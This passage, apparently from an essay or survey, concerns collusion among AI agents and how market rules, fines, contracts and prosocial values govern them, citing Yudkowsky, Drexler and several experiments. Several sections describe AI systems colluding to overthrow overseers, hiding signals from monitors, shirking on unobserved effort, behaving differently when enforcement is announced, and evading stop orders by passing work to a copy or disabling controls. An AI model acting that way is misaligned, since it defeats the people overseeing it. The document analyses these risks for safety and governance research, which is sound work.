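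Kundu and colleagues rank the moral-question score just above CoopEval's mediators, but they seem to compare results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the moral-question score was 0.73 on the scale used earlier, below repetition at 0.77 and mediation at 0.83. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, so a large cartel might be difficult to sustain by similarity alone.

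### Could advanced AIs always join forces?

Some safety proposals have AI systems check or compete with one another, which works only if the systems don't collude. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced systems would collude. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. In his view, they could establish trust by reasoning about one another's code, and humans could not take part because they can't do this reliably.

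Having different goals would not prevent such a deal. Suppose two systems each assign a value of 1 to controlling the future, and 0 to either the other system controlling it or both being shut down. Each would rather join the other in overthrowing their overseers and toss a coin for control, which has an expected value of 0.5, than see both shut down. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from any deal.

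Program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz described in 2004, gives trust through code a precise basis in game theory. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself, both cooperate and get 2. A player that submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This sustains cooperation in a single round without payments or an outside enforcer.

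Requiring the programs to match exactly is fragile, because one extra space in either program would make both defect. Later versions cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Agents wouldn't have to reveal their own code, because each could write a small negotiating program and submit it to a system that runs both programs and reveals only the result.

The theory assumes that the program a player reads is the one that controls the other player's action. Nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation, and it is unknown whether advanced AIs could prove this about one another. But they may not need such proofs to collude. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues that misaligned systems could form an alliance without inspecting code. The 1,200 agents in the July 2026 security evaluation coordinated through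 ordinary messages.

Drexler replies that designers can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that collusion among systems that only answer questions "can readily be avoided", even if they are superintelligent. Collusion becomes harder as the participants become more numerous, diverse and adversarial. Suppose 20 systems examine a dangerous design, and each has a 10% chance of reporting the danger. The chance that at least one reports it is 88% if their decisions are independent, but only 10% if all 20 are copies that always act alike.

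Critics also object that dividing AI into separate services would either lose what makes it intelligent or leave one service so capable that it poses the whole alignment problem. Drexler answers that the argument about collusion does not depend on AI having limited intelligence.

The disagreement depends largely on what kind of systems people build. Yudkowsky's argument applies to systems that have goals for the wider world and can act together on a shared opportunity. Drexler's requires designers to keep the systems' tasks, information and incentives separate, but developers may prefer to build one general agent. His 88% case also requires the systems to be truly independent. Kundu and colleagues' five models came from four developers, yet their similarity scores were between 62% and 99% on every test except the exam. Agreement on test questions doesn't show that models would keep the same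 secret, but it is a reason to doubt that buying models from several companies is enough to ensure independence.

Drexler's reply seems stronger for a panel of question-answering systems set up by one designer than for an open agent market. In a market, agents remember past dealings, send messages and pursue their owners' profits, and nobody controls which models the owners choose. Yudkowsky claims only that people are not on course to solve the problems on his list in time, not that any of them is impossible in principle.

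### Making collusion harder

Idowu and colleagues divide the measures people use against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose AI versions of each. Many of these proposals have not yet been tried on language models.

One approach is to withhold the information that colluding agents need. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices, which could have served as signals to competitors. An agent platform could show sellers only average prices after a delay, or hide the winning bid that Fish and colleagues' bidders saw. It could also change agents' pseudonyms regularly to break up partnerships. But honest agents would lose information too, and changing pseudonyms would prevent agents from building reputations.

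A platform can also make it easier for new sellers to enter. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, and then launched low-cost brands to protect their market share. In an agent market, a newcomer that runs the same model as the existing sellers might adopt their prices, so the platform should also encourage a variety of models. Keppo and colleagues (2025), cited by Idowu and colleagues, found less collusion among language models when there were more agents and more varied algorithms. But variety does not guarantee competitive prices, since Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices above the competitive level even when their prompts differed.

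Leniency for the first to report gives colluding agents a reason to betray each other. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Suppose two firms each gain 500 from collusion before a review that has a 0.3 chance of catching them, and the sanction is 1,200 each. The expected sanction is 360, so collusion is worth 140 to each firm. If the first firm to report goes free and keeps its gain, while the other is certain to pay the sanction, the first ends up with 500 and the other loses 700.

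| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 140 | −700 |
| Report | 500 | −100 |

If both report, each has an even chance of being first. Reporting is better whatever the partner does, so both firms should expect to lose 100, and neither has a reason to start colluding. The sanction must be larger than their combined gain of 1,000. If it were 800, they could take turns reporting and still gain 200 between them each time.

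Similar agents could defeat this scheme. An agent that thinks its partner would report whenever it did expects −100 from reporting and 140 from silence, so it stays silent. In this example, silence is the better choice once the chance of a matching report is above 60%. Leniency therefore works best between different models. It also assumes that an agent can recognise collusion and produce evidence of it, but an agent that has only learned that high prices are profitable may not be able to.

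Banerjee (2023), whom Idowu and colleagues cite, proposes a rule for pricing algorithms that doesn't require a confession. The platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price if the others punish it by cutting theirs. If the sellers expect the platform to keep its promise, they race to cut prices, and the platform never has to pay.

Regulators also use statistical screens to look for patterns that are rare under competition, such as bids that are unusually close together or rivals that take turns winning. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that screens trained on cartels in one country can work in others. But two copies of a model may set similar prices without coordinating, and people may not know what competition should look like in a new kind of market.

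Auditors of software agents can also run a test that investigators of human cartels can't. They can replay the market from the same point with one agent's price lowered, much as Fish and colleagues replayed it with different notes. If the other agents respond with an unprofitable price war, they are probably enforcing a cartel. If they hardly respond, the high prices may come from the model or the prompt, and changing those could work better than a fine. Auditors would need access to every agent in the market, which owners may refuse to give.

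### Useful contracts and cartels

A contract can help agents cooperate or help them form a cartel. Suppose the two firms agree that whichever makes more than 30 units must pay the other 150. Without the contract, a firm can earn up to 1,012.50 by cheating. With it, cheating earns at most 862.50, less than the 900 from keeping to the limit. This contract works like the earlier one for careful work, and a platform's software could enforce both in the same way, but the two differ in who bears the cost.

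| Agreement | Gain to the two parties | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents do careful work | 2 | None |
| Y stays out of the auction | 7 | Seller loses 7 |
| Each firm makes only 30 units | 200 | Customers lose 700 |

Adding up gains and losses would not be enough to identify a cartel. The auction agreement leaves the total unchanged, since X gets the hour with or without it, but the bidders' gain comes entirely from the seller, who never agreed to it.

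Some useful agreements also leave outsiders worse off at first. If the five fishing agents limit their catch to 10 tons each, buyers get 50 tons in the first month instead of 60. But over a year they get 600 tons, whereas without the limit they get 160 before the lake is empty. Evaluators should therefore compare outsiders' outcomes over the whole period with what would have happened to them without the agreement.

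A platform could refuse to enforce contracts that restrict prices, output or bids unless somebody represents the people who would bear the cost. That would not stop agents from keeping prices high without a contract, so the platform would also have to track what customers pay.

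## How much alignment each agent still needs

A platform that tracks what customers pay can make price-fixing unprofitable, whatever the sellers' agents want. If rules could deal with every serious harm this way, designers could stop worrying about what agents want. Writers on agent populations disagree about how much rules can do, but few think rules are enough on their own.

### Law, incentives and values

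The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to relying on rules alone. His blog post *Prefer law to values* compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. A newcomer would hardly care how the residents answer surveys about their values, but would want them to trade on good terms and respect other people's property. Hanson argues that if robots get what they want mainly through trade, people shouldn't much care what the robots want. Once robots are far more capable than people, people would live like retirees abroad, off property that the robots respect because the same law keeps the peace among robots.

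Hanson still needs robots to have one disposition, to be law-abiding. A reader replied that designers who can make robots value obeying the law could give them other values too. That is a fair objection to neglecting values, but obeying the law is a smaller demand than sharing people's values and probably easier to test.

The team that built the governance graph expects less of agents. In a companion paper, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a capable model can acquire goals that its developers neither intended nor noticed. They describe an agent that learned a video game in which the coin always lay at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right end. The team therefore looks for environments in which compliance is an agent's best response, and presents this as an addition to training on human feedback.

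A designer can make compliance an agent's best response only by threatening something the agent values. This remedy is harder to apply when a developer can't detect the agent's goal, because the developer can't know which penalty would work. For example, a fine in coins would not deter an agent whose only goal is to run to the right.

Tomašev and colleagues spread the burden over four layers of defence:

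1. Market design covers sandboxes, taxes, bonds, reputation and the other rules under which agents interact.
2. Baseline agent safety sets the standards each agent must meet before it enters the market and while it takes part.
3. Monitoring and oversight includes tracking risks to the whole system, constant adversarial testing and human overseers who can intervene.
4. Regulation adds legal liability, insurance, international standards and limits on the accumulation of computing power.

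Market design is the primary layer, but Tomašev and colleagues say its effectiveness depends on the agents, each of which must be aligned, robust against manipulation and built so that authorised overseers can stop it safely. If each of the four layers independently missed a tenth of harmful acts, one harmful act in 10,000 would get past them all, but if they all missed the same acts, one in ten would. An agent that searches for an act all four layers miss makes the second case more likely, so the layers protect better against accidents than against a determined opponent.

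*Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) proposes mediation because agents that each serve their own stakeholder can reach equilibria that are bad for everyone. By contrast, *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents must also be prosocial, meaning they give weight to other parties' welfare.

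### Trading fines against values

In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, fines and values can replace each other at a fixed rate. Let *w* again be the weight an agent gives to the other side's payoff, and let *F* be the expected fine for defecting. Subtracting *F* from the earlier payoffs for defecting shows that cooperating is better, whatever the other agent does, when

2*w* + *F* > 1.

| Weight on the other side's payoff | Expected fine must exceed |
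|---|---|
| −1 (wants the other side to lose) | 3 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

If the platform catches one skimped job in four, it has to fine an indifferent agent more than 4 to deter skimping, but a fine just above 2 is enough for an agent with a weight of 0.25. Slightly considerate agents can therefore be deterred with smaller fines. But where the platform can't detect skimping at all, only agents with a weight above one half do careful work.

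### Experiments that vary both

An experiment can measure the trade-off between rules and agents' dispositions only if it varies both. Huang and colleagues did this with five models. In one scenario, two rival AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud, and whether to put real or only token effort into them. A contract between the companies can require safeguards, but it can't specify effort, because outsiders can't see it.

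The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's total, and gave a third set neither instruction. The agents played without a contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with a contract that another model turned into code. The code could impose fines, move payoffs between the agents or replace a forbidden action. The table shows the average scores in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, where 100 means the agents always reached the best joint outcome.

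| | Selfish instruction | Neither instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Huang and colleagues found that selfish agents under enforced contracts took the cooperative action 82% of the time but often put in little effort, and fell 60 points short of the best outcome. In a simpler version without an effort choice, the shortfall was 16 points and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that contracts and prosociality are substitutes when a contract can cover everything that matters and complements when it can't.

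The results fit the claim that values fill a gap left by contracts better than the claim that the two are complements when effort is hidden. If they were complements, the prosocial instruction would have helped more under an enforced contract. Instead, it raised the score of selfish agents by 99.5 points without a contract but by only 61 points with an enforced one, so values and contracts each reduced the need for the other.

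The middle column, for agents with neither instruction, is perhaps more relevant to deployed models. The enforced contract added 78 points for these agents, twice as much as for selfish agents, and an unenforced agreement did just as well. These models seem to have needed an agreement more than enforcement. But a sample prompt tells the agent to honour its commitment, and agents without a contract could not communicate at all, so the agreement itself may explain only part of the gain.

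The near-perfect scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because the prosocial instruction was to maximise the total that the score measures, and the prompt listed the payoffs. This setup tests whether models follow an instruction, not whether training can give them lasting values. The score is also strict. Selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without contracts.

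Huang and colleagues also ran a fishing game based on GovSim. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's total gain by about 120 tons and kept the fishery alive four months longer. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered the gain by 28 tons when the fish stock grew at a predictable rate, because the agents had set their catch limits too low. A better limit would have been easy to write, but when a contract was clearly inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

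The researchers estimated how much weight each model gives the other player's interests, based on how it played without instructions or contracts. Converted to the *w* used here, the estimates are about 0.8 for GPT-4o, 0.1 for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other three. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, exceeds the 0.5 needed for careful work without a fine.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) varied the rules of a market and its share of hostile agents. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3, all instructed to be selfish, had to trade three perishable goods. Every 50 rounds, the researchers added programs that always took a partner's goods and delivered nothing, until these programs made up 47% of the market. The table gives the original agents' average utility over 50 rounds under five of the eight sets of rules.

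| Rule | No hostile agents, rounds 1–50 | 47% hostile, rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 |
| Fines from a central regulator | 318 | 319 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 |
| Punishment by peers | 189 | 160 |

The choice of rule mattered more than the number of hostile agents. Contracts did badly because the agents traded only about a fifth as often as they did with communication alone. However, each rule had only one run. The hostile agents also arrived as the others gained experience, so the rise under mediation may partly reflect learning. Programs that always cheat are easy to recognise from their records. An agent that traded honestly for 100 rounds and then cheated on one large deal would have been a harder test.

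Neither experiment shows which dispositions owners will choose. Tewolde points out that prosocial prompts and training help only when providers and users choose to use them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it suited them, and warns that without real institutional incentives, owners may encourage such breaches for profit.

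### What penalties cannot deter

Suppose an agent gains 50 from a forbidden act and can lose at most 200, counting its bond and its reputation. If the platform detects the act 20% of the time, the agent expects to lose 40 and goes ahead. At a 30% detection rate, it expects to lose 60 and complies.

Now suppose an agent values the harmful result itself at 500. It goes ahead even if detection is certain, because the result is worth more to it than the 200 it gives up. If one agent in 1,000 is like this, a population of 50,000 contains 50 of them.

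A larger bond could deter them, but the platform can't tell which agents need one, so it would have to require it from every agent. At a detection rate of 30%, each agent would have to put at least 1,667 at risk. The total across the population would rise from 10 million to about 83 million, and an agent that valued causing the harm at 5,000 would still not be deterred.

Human law has a related problem. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed "judgment-proof" parties, whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Liability gives them too little reason to take care, because they can't pay for harm beyond their assets. AI agents may be an extreme case. Wyse and colleagues note that owners can start and end agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. An agent created for one task might have nothing to lose except its bond. In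 *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey argue more generally that each aim of legal remedies, including deterrence, runs into difficulties when the wrongdoer is a robot.

The usual answer is to make owners liable for the harm their agents cause. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is dangerous and its harmful act costs other people 10,000, so the expected harm is 10 per agent. If the platform detects 30% of these acts and the owner compensates the victims only when it does, the expected liability is 3 per agent. An owner would then pay up to 3 for a test that removed the danger, although the test would save other people 10 on average.

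Liability of this kind encourages alignment by giving owners a reason to choose safer agents, but it doesn't change an agent's goals. If the owners' tests found 90% of the dangerous agents, five would remain in the population. If the tests also rejected 1% of the harmless agents, about 500 would need a second examination.

### Acts that the rules did not foresee

Rules can go wrong even when every agent wants to avoid losing money. For example, suppose a robot crossing a room can either knock over a vase worth 5 or walk around it, which usually costs the robot 2. On one day in ten, the robot carries medical supplies, which are light, so the detour costs it only 1. But on those days the delay costs a patient 50, so the robot should break the vase.

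If the contract can't refer to what the boxes hold, the same fine for breaking the vase applies every day:

- With a fine above 2, the robot always walks round. This wastes 46 on each medical day, or 4.6 per trip on average.
- With a fine below 1, it always breaks the vase. This wastes 3 on each ordinary day, or 2.7 per trip.
- With a fine between 1 and 2, it breaks the vase on ordinary days and walks round on medical days, which is wrong every time and wastes 7.3 per trip.

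A robot that weighed everyone's costs equally would choose correctly on both kinds of day.

Huang and colleagues prove a general result of this type. A mechanism has to treat situations alike if its rules don't distinguish between them. If every available mechanism has some situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium, then every mechanism has an expected loss of at least the probability of the rarest situation times the smallest loss from a wrong choice. In the vase example, this is 0.3 per trip.

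The proof assumes that self-interested agents won't choose a best outcome in some situations, and it follows almost immediately that some value is lost. The theorem therefore doesn't show how common such situations are or how much value is lost in them. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They also discuss an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may not need to describe every situation in advance. Other economists have disputed those conditions.

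The best defence of rules is that they need not list every case. Courts apply broad standards such as reasonable care, and a judge who later learned that the boxes held medicine could waive the fine for breaking the vase. A robot that expected this would break the vase only when it was carrying medicine. A broad standard can also cover an act that nobody imagined when the rule was written.

This works only if somebody notices the harm and can establish the facts afterwards. The agent must also be able to predict what the judge would consider reasonable. Broad standards thus reduce the need for an agent to share people's values, but increase the need for it to understand them.

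### Harm that nobody can undo

A platform can reverse a payment or refund a bad report, but it can't make people forget a leaked medical record. Penalties also come too late if the harm destroys the institution meant to impose them. For harms like these, designers would do better to block the act or delay it until somebody has checked it.

Unlike a fine, blocking works no matter how much the agent values the result. But it has to work every time. Suppose each of the 50 undeterred agents makes one attempt a day, and a filter stops 99% of attempts independently. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds within a week is 97%. A filter that stops 99.9% lowers this to 30%, and so does screening that leaves only five such agents. Doing both lowers it to about 3%. In this case, cutting the number of undeterred agents tenfold reduces the risk about as much as cutting the filter's failure rate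 tenfold, so a designer can start with whichever is easier.

The designer must also be able to stop an attempt that has begun. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to interrupt a single action or shut down the whole agent. Automated systems would hold some of these powers where people would be too slow. They also want a safe way to resume work after a false alarm, which should make overseers less reluctant to intervene.

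Controls such as stop orders depend partly on the agent's disposition. An agent that treats a stop order as an obstacle to its task might pass the work to a copy or disable the control. Tomašev and colleagues' design also gives each agent a local sandbox, but they concede that strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable. It therefore seems that agents must accept interruption even when nothing physically forces them to.

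### Agents stronger than their enforcers

Hanson expects people to keep their property after robots have far surpassed them, but it isn't obvious why the robots would allow this. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post responding to him, offers the best reason to think they might.

The post describes law as a commitment by a large majority, measured by power, to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. Even agents without compassion have two reasons to obey such a law. An agent that wants to rob a weak minority must first persuade most of the powerful to join it, and anyone it approaches could report the plot and have it punished. Potential allies also have to consider that a majority that has robbed one minority may later rob another that includes them.

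How much alignment each agent needs depends heavily on how many agents are powerful. Suppose 1,000 agents are equally powerful, and a plotter has to recruit 500 others. If each recruit has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.7%. If three agents together hold most of the power, the plotter needs only two recruits, and the chance that nobody reports it is 98%. If one agent is more powerful than all the others combined, it needs no recruits, and according to the post, law can't restrain it. The 0.7% figure also doesn't hold if the 1,000 agents are copies that tend to make the same decision, because their decisions aren't independent.

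*Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that an obvious dividing line between people and AI systems would be dangerous. If everyone expects the AI systems to side with one another, each one risks less by joining an attack on people. Such an attack would also set less of a precedent for later attacks among the AI systems. The post therefore recommends the same laws for everyone, many different kinds of AI system, and trade and friendship between people and AI systems.

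This advice conflicts with some of the safeguards discussed earlier. A sandbox economy with its own currency and rules, overseen by humans, separates agents from people. The separation makes sense while people can enforce it, but it could leave them more exposed if the agents later became the stronger side.

Rules can help by preventing any agent from becoming that strong. A reader of Hanson's post made this a condition of any acceptable law, and the limits on computing power in the fourth layer of defence serve the same purpose. If those rules fail, people depend on whatever values the strongest agent has.

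### People outside the market

Agents that care about one another can still harm everyone else. The prosocial agents in the experiments by Huang and colleagues maximised the players' total payoff, and the same goal could harm customers in the earlier pricing example. If each firm's agent valued the other firm's profit as much as its own, both would make 30 units, as in the cartel. Customers would pay 70 instead of 60, even though nobody had threatened or deceived anyone.

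An agent that gave customers' gains the same weight as profits would avoid this. But it would keep producing until the price fell to the production cost of 40, so its owner would make no profit and would soon replace it. Owners are therefore unlikely to accept full impartiality, and a well-run market does not require it.

The strongest argument for rules is that they can protect people who aren't parties to a deal. A tax can charge agents for the harm they do to outsiders, and a court can let those outsiders sue. Someone still has to discover and measure the harm, but that is also true when agents care about outsiders. A delivery agent that cares about downstream residents can't protect them from a chemical that nobody has linked to their illness.

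Agents could instead refuse a short list of acts, such as price-fixing and illegal dumping, and otherwise pursue their owners' interests. A single owner who chose such an agent might lose business to less scrupulous rivals. If the market admits only agents that pass a test for these refusals, rivals have to accept the same limits, so choosing an aligned agent does not put an owner at a disadvantage. The agents' refusals in turn prevent violations that the rule's enforcers would miss.

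Designing the test requires knowing which dispositions matter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes studying how individual agents' properties affect the outcomes of their interactions, then evaluating agents for those properties. The results could inform agent design and regulation.

### Visible transactions and opaque minds

Tomašev and colleagues claim that a population of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. This is plausible for payments, quantities and access to data, which software can record and block. Agents in a team also have to pass work to one another, so in the financial report example, an overseer could check the revenue figures before another agent analysed them. A single model might pass the figures from one step to the next internally.

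An agent's visible messages don't reveal everything it knows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents may hold information about their tasks in internal representations that are neither visible nor interpretable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents could also hide signals in price patterns, product descriptions or the timing of their actions. In the hidden-effort game, selfish agents mostly complied with the contract on the observable action but shirked on effort, which was hidden.

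The comparison with a single AGI is also uneven, because such a system has to send messages and make payments to affect the world too, and regulators could monitor those. A population's extra interactions give overseers more to inspect, but they don't make any agent's opaque mind easier to read.

Good behaviour under rules can hide an agent's disposition, so a clean record may reflect the rules more than the agent. Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same contract in two versions of a game and changed only whether the prompt said the contract would be enforced. The model broke it 4% of the time when the prompt said so and 27% when it didn't. The result comes from one model.

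If an agent can lose at most 200 and forbidden acts are detected 30% of the time, the expected penalty is at most 60, and a purely self-interested agent avoids every forbidden act worth less than that to it. Its record matches that of an agent that would never commit a forbidden act, until an opportunity worth more than 60 arrives. To tell the two apart beforehand, a platform would have to test them on simulated opportunities above that value, or in a sandbox where they believe nobody will punish them.
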